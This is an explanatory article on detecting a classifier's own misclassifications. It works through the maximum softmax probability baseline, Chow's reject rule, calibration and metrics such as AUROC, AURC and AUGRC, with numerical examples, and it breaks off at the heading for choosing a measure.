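# Misclassification detection: training a classifier to signal its own errors with outliers, mixup and related methods

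## The task and the softmax baseline

Misclassification detection is the problem of telling a classifier's wrong predictions from its right ones without access to the correct answers. A classifier is a program, nearly always a neural network, that assigns an input such as a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes. It can also return a confidence score, which is any number that should be higher when the prediction is more likely to be right. With a good score, a hospital can act on confident diagnoses and pass doubtful ones to a doctor. Researchers also call the problem failure prediction. It is closely related to selective classification, in which a system withholds low-confidence predictions.

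In an invented example, a network classifies photographs as adult, child or dog. Nearly all the suits in its training photographs were on adults, so a suit became strong evidence for "adult". Given a picture of a child in a suit, the network returns "adult" with a probability of 84%. *OpenMix* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) uses a suit in much the same way to show how one telling feature can draw an image into the wrong class. The figure of 84% does not by itself reveal the mistake. A user could catch it from the probability only if correct predictions generally had higher probabilities.

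### Prediction, score and threshold

For an input $x$, the classifier produces a predicted class $\hat{y}(x)$ and a confidence score $\kappa(x)$. The user picks a threshold $\delta$ and accepts the prediction if $\kappa(x) \ge \delta$. Otherwise the system rejects it and may ask a person or consult another sensor. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the fraction of inputs whose predictions are accepted, and should lower the error rate among accepted predictions.

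The threshold depends on how much risk the user can accept, and it can change between applications. Researchers can instead improve how the score orders inputs. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) say that, of any two inputs, the one with the higher score should ideally be the one the classifier is more likely to get right.

The usual score comes straight from the network's output. The last layer produces one raw number per class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

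$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

Suppose the logits for the child in the suit are 4 for adult, 2 for child and 1 for dog. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The largest, 0.844, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

A second photograph shows an adult in a swimming costume, and the network gives it logits of 2, 1.5 and 1. It again predicts "adult", this time correctly, but the MSP is only 0.51. A threshold of 0.7 therefore accepts the wrong prediction for the child and rejects the right one for the swimmer. No threshold can do the reverse, because the wrong prediction has the higher MSP. Changing their order requires a different score or a different network.

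### Chow's rule

The idea of rejecting when the largest class probability is low is much older than deep learning. Chow (1957) treated the recognition of printed characters as a decision problem, with weights for errors, rejections and correct recognitions, and took the statistics of the characters and the noise as given. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, set out the modern form. Let a wrong prediction cost 1, a correct one 0 and a rejection $\varepsilon$, and let $p(y \mid x)$ be the true probability of class $y$ given the input. Predicting the most probable class then has an expected cost of $1 - \max_y p(y \mid x)$, while rejecting costs $\varepsilon$ whatever the input. Choosing the cheaper option for each input separately also minimises the total, so the optimal rule is to accept when

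$$\max_y p(y \mid x) > 1 - \varepsilon$$

and to reject when the largest probability falls below that value. At equality the choice makes no difference. If a rejection costs 0.2, the system should accept above 0.8. It does not need the exact probability for this: as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

Many users cannot quantify how bad a rejection is. They may instead want the highest coverage at a fixed error rate, or the lowest error rate at a fixed coverage. Franc and colleagues prove that these versions of the problem lead to the same kind of rule, except that some ties require a random choice. They also cover the practical case of a fixed, imperfect classifier. The best rule then thresholds the probability that this classifier's prediction is wrong, and any score that sorts the inputs in the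 same order works too.

Even the true class probabilities would not perfectly separate errors from correct predictions. If the most probable class for an image has a true probability of 0.9, predicting it will be wrong one time in ten, and no score based on the image alone can show which predictions are wrong. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) calls this part of the shortfall Bayes noise.

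The MSP amounts to Chow's rule with the network's estimates in place of the true probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule is no longer optimal when the estimates contain errors, and a neural network's estimates contain fairly systematic errors.

### Why a trained network departs from the true probabilities

Most of the evidence on those errors comes from three labelled image datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test colour images in 10 classes. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in 100 classes, which makes it a harder test. ImageNet has millions of images in 1,000 classes.

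Training normally uses one-hot labels, which put a 1 on the labelled class and a 0 on every other, even for a blurred picture on which human annotators would disagree. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is then $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. Consider a training photograph of an adult with the same logits as before (4, 2 and 1). The network classifies it correctly and the loss is 0.17. Doubling the logits to 8, 4 and 2 doesn't change the prediction, but raises the probability to 0.98 and cuts the loss to 0.02. The loss would reach zero only at a probability of exactly 1, which no finite logits produce, so training can always reduce the loss by raising the confidence further.

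Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, traced overconfidence partly to this mechanism. Once a large network classifies almost all its training images correctly, it can still lower the loss by becoming more confident. They observed this in a 110-layer ResNet, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-100. Late in training, the cross-entropy on test images got worse while the test error fell from 29% to 27%, so stopping earlier to limit overconfidence would have left the test error higher. Zhu and colleagues point out in the OpenMix paper that near-perfect training accuracy also leaves few mistakes in the training set for a method to learn from.

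The resulting gap can be large. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) cites a wide residual network on CIFAR-100 with an average top probability of 87% but an accuracy of 72%. The paper attributes overconfidence only partly to model size, because its analysis finds that logistic regression, a far simpler model, also tends to be overconfident.

Not all neural networks are overconfident, though. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer designs, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, gave probabilities that were on the whole too low on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was underconfident even though it was right 86.2% of the time. For misclassification detection, whether scores are too high or too low matters less than how they rank predictions. If all the scores are too high but correct predictions still score above wrong ones, a threshold can separate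 the two. Detection gets worse when some wrong predictions score above correct ones.

### Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested how well the maximum softmax probability (MSP) separates correct predictions from incorrect ones in ordinary classifiers, with no special training for the purpose. They presented the paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2017, and it made the MSP the standard point of comparison.

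The design is simple. They trained a classifier, ran it on a test set, divided the predictions into right and wrong, and compared the MSPs of the two groups. Their main measure was the failure AUROC, the probability that a random correct prediction scores higher than a random wrong one; a score with no information gets 50%. They did this for images, film reviews, news topics and the tagging of words by part of speech. Four of the results:

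| Test set | Test error | Mean MSP of wrong predictions | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.69% | 86% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.96% | 80% | 93% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 66% | 87% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 11.9% | 74% | 82% |

The CIFAR-10 row shows why the baseline surprised people. The network misclassified about 500 of 10,000 images, and its average MSP on those mistakes was 80%, so reading MSP as the probability of being right would be badly misleading. But correct predictions tended to score even higher. In 93 of 100 random pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction, the correct one had the higher MSP. Hendrycks and Gimpel noted that the softmax probability is a poor measure of confidence on its own but is useful for comparing predictions with each other.

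They attributed the inflated values to the exponential in the softmax, which turns a small difference in logits into a large difference in probability. Their digit classifier gave random noise an average MSP of 91%. They also built a second detector, which added a part to the network that reconstructs the input, and it beat the MSP by a wide margin at flagging distorted or foreign inputs. But they tested it only on that task, so the MSP remained the paper's baseline for finding the classifier's own mistakes on ordinary test images.

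### Calibration, unknown classes and errors

Hendrycks and Gimpel used one score, the maximum softmax probability, to detect both misclassified and out-of-distribution examples. Later work on calibration used "confidence" in a third sense. Progress on one of these three problems may not carry over to the others.

Calibration asks whether the number is correct as a frequency. In the example that Guo and colleagues give, 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should contain 80 correct ones. Formally, with $\hat{p}$ for the confidence and $y$ for the true class, a classifier has perfect calibration if

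$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0, 1].$$

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection aims to identify inputs that differ in kind from the training data, most often because they belong to a class that was absent from training. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, illustrate how this differs from misclassification detection with a classifier for apes and bears. A picture of a meerkat is an OOD input, and either label will be wrong. An ape of a breed missing from the training set is also unusual, but the classifier may well label it correctly, leaving no error to detect. If the classifier mistakes an ordinary bear for an ape, the input is not an outlier, so an OOD benchmark rewards a method for accepting it, whereas misclassification detection counts it as a miss. Jaeger and colleagues object that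 much OOD research is presented as a way to catch a classifier's failures but is tested on detecting outliers instead.

Mistakes on known classes may also be harder to detect than OOD inputs. Zhu and colleagues argue in the OpenMix paper that networks are typically more confident on these mistakes than on OOD inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel's results only partly support this. Their CIFAR-100 network had a mean MSP of 66% on its own errors, which was higher than the 56% on scene photographs from another dataset but lower than the 77% on random noise.

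Confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated and still fail to rank correct predictions above errors. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test images right and assigns a confidence of 0.9 to every prediction. The scores are perfectly calibrated, because 90% of the predictions are correct. But they are useless for finding errors, because any threshold accepts either all the predictions or none.

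If the 900 correct predictions instead score 0.99 and the 100 wrong ones score 0.98, the calibration is terrible, because none of the predictions at 0.98 is right, but a threshold of 0.985 removes every error and nothing else. A method can therefore achieve either calibration or the separation of errors without the other, though the two goals do not conflict in principle. The true probability that each prediction is right, if anyone could compute it, would be perfectly calibrated and would also give the best ordering available from the input.

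This limits what recalibration can do for a finished network. Rabanser and Papernot note that a correction that preserves the order of the scores accepts the same predictions at any given coverage. Some corrections, such as histogram binning, make selection worse. Histogram binning replaces all the scores in an interval with a single value, so the choice among the tied predictions becomes random. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant, can reorder inputs somewhat, but Rabanser and Papernot found that it left the quality of selection largely unchanged on CIFAR-100.

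### Where a method can intervene

A method that aims to beat the plain MSP has to change the order of the predictions, and it can do so at four points:

- **Training data.** Add images from classes outside the task, or blends of two images, with labels that teach the network where to be less certain.
- **Loss.** Add a term that penalises a wrong ordering, for example by comparing confidence with how often the network has classified each training image correctly so far.
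- **Optimisation.** Steer training towards flat minima, settings of the weights around which small changes barely affect the loss.
- **Score.** Leave the network as it is and compute a different number from its logits or internal features, or train a second network to predict whether the first one is right.

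## Measuring error detection

Researchers measure how well confidence ranks correct predictions above wrong ones to tell whether a change to the data, the loss, the optimisation or the confidence score has helped. They use several metrics for this, which can give conflicting results even on a test set of ten images.

Suppose a classifier labels ten images and gets eight right. Two confidence scores, A and B, rank the same ten predictions from most confident (rank 1) to least confident (rank 10). Score A puts the two errors at ranks 1 and 10, so the most confident prediction is wrong. Score B puts them at ranks 5 and 6.

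### Failure AUROC, FPR95 and AUPR-Error

Failure AUROC, the measure that Hendrycks and Gimpel reported, compares every correct prediction with every wrong one. Let $C$ be the set of correct predictions, $W$ the set of wrong ones and $\kappa_i$ the confidence of prediction $i$. Then

$$\text{AUROC}_f = \frac{1}{|C|\,|W|}\sum_{i \in C}\sum_{j \in W}\left(\mathbb{1}[\kappa_i > \kappa_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[\kappa_i = \kappa_j]\right)$$

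where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) uses the same convention of counting a tie as one half.

Pairing each of the eight correct predictions with each of the two errors gives 16 pairs. Under score A, no correct prediction outranks the error at rank 1 and all eight outrank the error at rank 10, so score A orders 8 of the 16 pairs correctly. Score B also orders 8 correctly, because four correct predictions outrank each error. Both scores therefore have a failure AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance.

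The name refers to the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of correct predictions that the system accepts against the share of wrong ones it accepts as the threshold falls. Correct predictions are the positive class here, but *ShiftGuard* (2026), on image classification with controlled risk, treats wrong predictions as the positive class. The area stays the same if the score is also reversed, because the same pairs of correct and wrong predictions are compared. Other measures do change, so a paper has to state which class is positive.

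FPR95 is the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. With correct predictions as the positive class, let $\delta_{95}$ be the highest threshold that accepts at least 95% of them. Then

$$\text{FPR95} = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{j \in W}\mathbb{1}[\kappa_j \ge \delta_{95}]$$

and lower is better. With only eight correct predictions, reaching 95% means accepting all eight. Score A achieves this by accepting ranks 1 to 9, which lets in one of the two errors, so its FPR95 is 50%. Score B has to accept everything, so its FPR95 is 100%.

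If errors are the positive class instead, the metric is the share of correct predictions the system must reject in order to catch 95% of the errors. With score A, that share is 100%, because one error is ranked at the top. With score B, the system can keep ranks 1 to 4, so it rejects only half the correct predictions. Changing the positive class therefore reverses which score looks better.

AUPR-Error is the area under the precision-recall curve with errors as the positive class. The system flags predictions from the least confident upwards. Precision is the share of flagged predictions that are wrong, and recall is the share of all errors flagged so far. A common way to compute the area takes the precision at the point where each error turns up and averages these values:

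$$\text{AUPR-Error} = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{j \in W}\text{precision}(j)$$

Score A ranks the two errors first and tenth among the ten predictions, giving precisions of 1 and 0.20 and an average of 0.60. Score B ranks them fifth and sixth, giving precisions of 0.20 and 0.33 and an average of 0.27. Higher is better, but an uninformative score gets roughly the classifier's error rate, so 0.20 is about chance level for a classifier that is wrong 20% of the time and well above chance for one that is wrong 5% of the time.

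### The risk-coverage curve and the areas under it

The risk-coverage curve describes what happens to a user who accepts the most confident predictions and withholds the rest. Sort the $n$ predictions by falling confidence, and let $e_{(i)}$ be 1 if the prediction at rank $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. Accepting the first $k$ gives a coverage of $k/n$ and a selective risk of

$$R_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_{(i)}.$$

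Plotting $R_k$ against $k/n$ gives the curve. AURC, the area under it, is usually the plain average of the selective risk over all $n$ coverages:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} R_k$$

Lower is better, and papers often multiply the result by 1,000. The selective risks for the two scores are:

| Accepted predictions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
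| Score A | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Score B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The averages are 0.303 for A and 0.149 for B, so AURC can differ by a factor of two even when failure AUROC is the same.

Even a perfect ordering has an AURC above zero, because a user who accepts everything also accepts the errors. With the errors at ranks 9 and 10, the AURC would be 0.031. E-AURC, the excess AURC, subtracts this minimum:

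$$\text{E-AURC} = \text{AURC} - \text{AURC}^{*}$$

where $\text{AURC}^{*}$ belongs to the perfect ordering at the same accuracy. That leaves 0.272 for A and 0.118 for B.

AUGRC replaces the selective risk with the generalised risk, which divides the number of accepted errors by all $n$ inputs instead of by the $k$ accepted ones:

$$\tilde{R}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_{(i)} = \frac{k}{n}\,R_k$$

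AUGRC is the area under the curve of $\tilde{R}_k$ against coverage. For score A, the generalised risk is 0.1 from the first prediction through the ninth and 0.2 at the tenth. For score B, it is 0 through the fourth prediction, 0.1 at the fifth and 0.2 from the sixth on. Joining the points with straight lines, starting from zero at zero coverage, gives an area of 0.10 for both scores. A plain average over the ten coverages would give 0.11 for both.

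| Measure | Better when | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure AUROC | higher | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| FPR95 | lower | 50% | 100% |
| AUPR-Error | higher | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| AURC | lower | 0.303 | 0.149 |
| E-AURC | lower | 0.272 | 0.118 |
| AUGRC | lower | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Score A does better on FPR95 and AUPR-Error because it gives an error the lowest confidence, so a user would flag that error immediately. Score B does better on AURC because its four most confident predictions are correct. The two scores tie on failure AUROC and AUGRC because these effects cancel out.

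### Why accuracy has to count

Failure AUROC works well for comparing two scores on one classifier. Many training methods also change the classifier, and therefore which examples it gets wrong. Jaeger and colleagues object that each method then in effect creates its own test set. A method could improve its failure AUROC by lowering accuracy, if the added errors are easy to detect.

Failure AUROC can rise substantially even when a classifier gets worse. Suppose a classifier gets 950 of 1,000 images right and has a failure AUROC of 0.90. Retraining turns another 50 predictions into errors but gives them the lowest scores of all. The original 50 errors are as hard to separate from the remaining correct predictions as before, so their AUROC is still 0.90, while the new errors have an AUROC of 1. Each group makes up half of the errors, so the overall AUROC rises to 0.95, even though accuracy has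 fallen from 95% to 90%.

FPR95 also does not reflect the classifier's accuracy. At an FPR95 of 40%, about 2% of the predictions a classifier accepts are wrong if its accuracy is 95%, and about 10% are wrong if its accuracy is 80%.

Reporting accuracy next to failure AUROC exposes the problem, but readers must still decide how to weigh one against the other. Jaeger and colleagues wanted a single score that applies to any confidence measure and includes its effect on the classifier, so they recommended AURC as the primary measure for all work on detecting failures. An uninformative confidence score has an expected AURC equal to the classifier's error rate, so a method that makes more mistakes has a worse baseline. In the example with 1,000 images, AURC would not improve, because at every coverage the user accepts at least as many errors as before.

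### The objection to AURC

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, agree that evaluation must account for accuracy but argue that AURC combines it with ranking in the wrong way. Bungert, Lüth and Jaeger worked on both papers, so the disagreement is partly a revision of their own earlier position.

Selective risk is the probability that a prediction is wrong given that the system has accepted it. This is the risk that matters to a patient whose diagnosis has passed the threshold. Traub and colleagues argue that someone developing a method, who has not yet fixed a threshold, should care about generalised risk, the probability that an arbitrary input leads to an error that the system accepts. Averaging selective risk over thresholds gives a handful of confident errors a lot of weight, because the denominator is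 tiny at low coverage.

Working out what one error contributes makes this concrete. An error at rank $t$ adds $1/k$ to the selective risk at every $k \ge t$, so its share of the AURC is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=t}^{n}\frac{1}{k}.$$

With the plain average, an error at rank $t$ among $n$ predictions adds $(n-t+1)/n^2$ to the AUGRC, an amount that falls linearly with rank. For ten predictions, an error at rank 1 adds 0.293 to the AURC and an error at rank 10 adds 0.010, a ratio of 29 to 1. The ratio for the AUGRC is 10 to 1. Nearly all of score A's AURC comes from one prediction.

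On a test set of 10,000 images, the AURC weights an error at rank 1 about 14 times as heavily as an error halfway down the list, and the AUGRC weights it twice as heavily.

AURC can even be lower for a system that is both less accurate and worse at ranking. Suppose a third system, C, gets seven of ten predictions right and puts its errors at ranks 4, 5 and 6. Its failure AUROC is 0.43, below the 0.5 of score A. Its AURC is nevertheless better, at 0.259 against A's 0.303, while its AUGRC is worse, at 0.165 against 0.10. Traub and colleagues construct a similar reversal with 20 predictions.

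On real data, AURC can disagree with both accuracy and failure AUROC, as a comparison of two confidence scores on CIFAR-10 showed. One score comes from DeepGamblers, a training method that gives the network an extra output for declining to answer. The other uses Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with random units switched off and measures how spread out the averaged class probabilities are. DeepGamblers had the higher accuracy and failure AUROC but the worse AURC. It made 446 errors, and four very confident ones produced the first four peaks in its risk curve, up to a coverage of about 27%. For both systems, the images behind the most confident errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

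Mislabelled images are a problem for AURC. With 446 errors in 10,000 predictions, a perfect ordering has an AURC of about 1.0 after multiplication by 1,000. One mislabelled image at rank 1, which the network may well have classified correctly, adds another 0.98, about as much as all 446 errors together in the perfect ordering. In the AUGRC, the same image adds 0.1, compared with a minimum of about 1.0.

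However, the criticism that AURC can reward a worse system depends on failure AUROC being the right definition of ranking quality. Traub and colleagues build this definition into their requirements for a good measure. One requirement is that the measure reflect how many swaps separate an ordering from the best one, as AUROC does. But system C is the better choice for someone who will accept only the top three predictions, because its top three are all correct, while score A ranks an error first.

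At any single coverage the two risks never disagree about which system is better, because the generalised risk is just the selective risk times the coverage. The dispute is about how to weigh one coverage against another:

$$\text{AURC} = \int_0^1 R(c)\,dc, \qquad \text{AUGRC} = \int_0^1 c\,R(c)\,dc$$

AURC gives 1% coverage the same weight as 99% coverage, but few users would deploy a classifier to accept only one prediction in a hundred. This favours AUGRC as a default, though the noise from wrong labels is a stronger reason to prefer it.

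### How AUGRC combines accuracy and ranking

AUGRC depends only on accuracy and failure AUROC, and a short argument shows why. Averaging over all coverages amounts to picking a random test input and using its confidence as the threshold. AUGRC is then the probability that a first random input is wrong and has higher confidence than a second one. Leaving ties aside, there are two ways for this to happen:

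- **The second input is correct.** The chance of drawing a wrong prediction and then a correct one is $(1-\text{acc})\cdot\text{acc}$. The wrong one has the higher confidence with probability $1-\text{AUROC}_f$.
- **The second input is also wrong.** The chance of drawing two wrong predictions is $(1-\text{acc})^2$. By symmetry, the first has the higher confidence half the time.

Adding the two gives the formula that Traub and colleagues derive by integration:

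$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC}_f)\cdot\text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2$$

For scores A and B, the first term is $0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.08$ and the second is $0.5 \times 0.04 = 0.02$, which add up to the 0.10 found earlier. A perfect ordering would leave only the second term. A random ordering gives a value equal to half the error rate, and the worst possible value is 0.5.

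Raising accuracy at a fixed failure AUROC always lowers the AUGRC, because the formula's derivative with respect to accuracy, $2\,\text{AUROC}_f\cdot\text{acc} - \text{acc} - \text{AUROC}_f$, is negative for any accuracy strictly between 0 and 1. Raising failure AUROC at a fixed accuracy also lowers the AUGRC. In the example of the retrained classifier with 1,000 images, failure AUROC improved from 0.90 to 0.95, but the AUGRC worsened from 0.0060 to 0.0095 because accuracy fell.

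To see whether the choice of measure matters in practice, Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores by both AURC and AUGRC on six image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers, wildlife photographs, tissue slides and a set of broad object categories drawn from ImageNet. They redrew each test set 500 times with replacement and averaged the ranks across the redraws. The top three scores differed between the two measures on five of the six datasets. Significance tests, corrected for the number of comparisons, indicated that each measure's own ranking was stable, so chance in the test data is unlikely to explain the differences.

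The change is smaller than the headline suggests. On the original test sets, without redrawing, the top three differ on only three of the six datasets: CIFAR-10, the house numbers and the ImageNet categories. Several scores there tie after rounding, and averaging ranks over redraws can separate near-ties. However, the DeepGamblers score rose from eighth place to third on CIFAR-10, and the averaged softmax probability from Monte Carlo dropout fell from third to seventh on the ImageNet categories. Traub and colleagues advise against picking a single best score from the rankings alone.

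### What E-AURC leaves in

E-AURC was meant to measure only how well a confidence score ranks predictions, by subtracting the best AURC that the classifier's accuracy allows. It doesn't fully succeed, because even a score with no information has an expected E-AURC that depends on accuracy.

For a large test set with accuracy $a$, a perfect ordering has no selective risk until coverage reaches $a$. Beyond that point, a share $(c-a)/c$ of the accepted predictions is wrong. Integrating from $a$ to 1 gives

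$$\text{AURC}^{*} = (1-a) + a\ln a.$$

For a classifier with accuracy $a$, a random ordering has an AURC of $1-a$, so its E-AURC is $-a \ln a$. This equals 0.049 at 95% accuracy and 0.179 at 80%. The failure AUROC is 0.5 in both cases, yet the E-AURC is almost four times as high for the less accurate classifier.

Subtracting the optimum from AUGRC leaves $(1-\text{AUROC}_f)\cdot\text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc})$, which also varies with accuracy. Dividing this by $\text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc})$ gives $1-\text{AUROC}_f$, so failure AUROC can be recovered exactly. This doesn't work for E-AURC, because each error's contribution depends on its position in the ranking.

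A partial repair is to rescale E-AURC so that a perfect ordering scores 0 and a random one scores 1. Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026), in *When should we trust the annotation?*, do this with what they call relative AURC:

$$\text{relAURC} = \frac{\text{AURC}-\text{AURC}^{*}}{\text{AURC}_{\text{random}}-\text{AURC}^{*}}$$

One system that identifies molecules from mass spectra makes so many errors that its plain AURC is high whichever confidence score is used. Its best ensemble of simple networks ranked the correct molecule first for only 13% of spectra. On the relative scale, the probability of the top candidate scored 0.37, while measures of uncertainty about the molecule's individual features scored above 0.9, close to random.

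Rescaling fixes the two ends of the scale, but values between them can still depend on accuracy. For example, if the share of errors a score accepts is always the square of the share of correct predictions it accepts, its failure AUROC is two thirds at any accuracy, but its relative AURC is about 0.50 when errors are very rare and 0.56 when half the predictions are wrong. Relative AURC also still gives heavy weight to confident errors. Score A has a relative AURC of 1.61, seemingly much worse than random, while score B has one of 0.70. Traub and colleagues make this objection to an earlier normalised AURC by Cattelan and Silva.

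### AURC as a weighted loss

A test set gives only an estimate of the AURC that a classifier would have on all the inputs it might meet. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, work out what the estimate is aiming at. Let $q(x)$ be the share of all inputs whose confidence is no higher than that of $x$, and let $\ell$ be the loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Then

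$$\text{AURC} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln\big(1-q(x)\big)\,\ell(x)\right].$$

The logarithm comes from adding up an error's effect over the curve. The system accepts a misclassified input at percentile $q$ at all coverages from $1-q$ to 1. At coverage $c$ it counts for $1/c$, which integrates to $-\ln(1-q)$ over this range. For the generalised risk, it counts for 1 at each of these coverages, so its total weight is $q$.

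In the AURC, an error at median confidence has a weight of 0.69, one at the 90th percentile 2.3, and one at the 99th 4.6. These weights have no upper limit, whereas AUGRC weights never exceed 1. Because the AURC weights average exactly 1, Zhou and colleagues describe the measure as redistributing the ordinary error rate towards high-confidence predictions.

For a finite test set, they replace the logarithm with

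$$\hat{\alpha}_i = H_n - H_{n-r_i}, \qquad H_m = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{m}$$

where $r_i$ is the rank counted from the least confident prediction and $H_0$ is 0. Averaging $\hat{\alpha}_i \ell_i$ over the test set gives exactly the usual AURC formula, so the familiar calculation turns out to be a principled estimator. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the two forms side by side. The main computing cost is sorting the predictions.

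The estimator is generally biased, though the bias shrinks with more data. Zhou and colleagues bound its error at a rate of $\sqrt{\ln n / n}$, so increasing the test set from 1,000 to 10,000 images cuts the bound by a factor of about 2.7. The estimated weights are least accurate for the most confident predictions, where they matter most to AURC. For an input in the middle of the ranking, the mean squared error of the estimated weight is roughly $1/n$, which soon becomes negligible. For the single most confident prediction, their formula gives about 1.6 however large the test set is.

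They split test sets of images and product reviews into batches of 8 to 1,024 and compared the AURC estimated from each batch with that of the full set. The estimates moved closer to the full-set value as the batches grew. They also tested SELE, a simpler lower bound on AURC from Franc and colleagues. It was too low, and doubling it usually made it too high.

A network can also train on the weighted form, since it is just an ordinary loss with weights. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 this way, its AURC was about 10% lower than after fine-tuning with cross-entropy. Fine-tuning with SELE worked just as well in this experiment, so a poor estimate of AURC can still be a useful training loss.

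### Different calculations under one name

Two papers that report AURC may have calculated it differently. The most common version averages the risk over all coverages. Other papers use the trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring points on the curve with straight lines. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which is about scientific claims, applies this rule to the points it gets by moving a threshold.

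Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, use the trapezoid rule from a coverage of $1/n$ up to 1 and then divide by the width of that range. They state the choice openly and warn that it makes the values slightly larger than an undivided integral. On the ten predictions, the three calculations give:

| Calculation | Score A | Score B |
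|---|---|---|
| Average over all coverages | 0.303 | 0.149 |
| Trapezoid from $1/n$ to 1 | 0.243 | 0.139 |
| Trapezoid divided by its width | 0.270 | 0.155 |

The gaps shrink as the test set grows. They hardly matter with 10,000 images but can matter with a few hundred, especially if one of the first predictions is wrong.

The Pap smear study shows that AURC also depends on how folds are combined and can change greatly with a single error. The study uses 917 images of single cells, divided into five folds that each serve once as the test set, and compares one network with an average of two. Averaging AURC over the folds gives 0.0045 for the single network and 0.0022 for the pair, a reduction of about half. Pooling all 917 predictions into one curve gives 0.0072 and 0.0020, a reduction of more than 70%. Albzour and Lam point out that pooling mixes confidence values adjusted with a different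 temperature in each fold, and they base their conclusions on the separate folds. Each fold has only about 183 images, so if the most confident prediction in a fold were wrong, that error would add roughly 0.03 to the fold's AURC, several times either average. The pair had the lower AURC in all five folds, which is better evidence for it than the size of the gap.

Ties also cause differences. If a score gives all ten predictions the same confidence, a program must still put them in some order. If the file happens to list the two errors last, a calculation that ignores ties returns 0.031, the value for a perfect ordering. *ShiftGuard* avoids this by taking the expected risk over random orders within each tied group, which correctly gives 0.20.

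Ties are rare among softmax probabilities but common when a language model states its confidence in words or numbers. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* reports that Qwen3-32B gave only eight different confidence values across a dataset of film-review sentences. A user then has only a few thresholds to choose from, and much of the curve depends on how the program interpolates between the resulting points.

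### Objections to AUGRC and to both areas

AUGRC has not displaced AURC. *ShiftGuard*, the chest X-ray study and the Pap smear study all still report AURC in 2026.

When accuracy is fixed, the AUGRC formula is a linear function of failure AUROC, so the two metrics rank confidence scores in the same order. Reporting both therefore adds no independent evidence when a paper compares several scores on one trained network. AURC does add information about where the errors fall in the ranking, though that information is noisy. AUGRC becomes useful when the methods being compared change the accuracy.

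*ECUAS$_n$* (2026) points out that AURC stays the same under any transformation that preserves the order of the scores, and the same is true of AUGRC. Neither measure therefore rewards a system for confidence values that a user can read as probabilities. The paper proposes measures that do, based on the cost of decisions. Whether ignoring these values is a defect depends on the task. Misclassification detection needs only the order, which is why Traub and colleagues reject measures that mix in calibration.

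A more serious gap is that these metrics can miss differences in how harmful errors are. *UtilityBench* (2026), which evaluates language models, proves that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage even though one makes much more harmful errors. It also constructs cases in which the system with the better AURC has the lower utility. The AUGRC also misses the difference in harm if it counts each error as 1, because generalised risk is selective risk times coverage.

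In the Pap smear results, the pair of networks halved the AURC and made fewer errors overall than the single network, 25 against 31. But it classified 14 abnormal cells as normal, while the single network did so with 10, and in cancer screening these errors do the most harm. Traub and colleagues designed AUGRC to accept other error functions, so a hospital could assign a loss of 10 to a missed abnormality and 1 to a false alarm. The formula for AUGRC in terms of accuracy and AUROC would then no longer hold.

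### Choosing a measure

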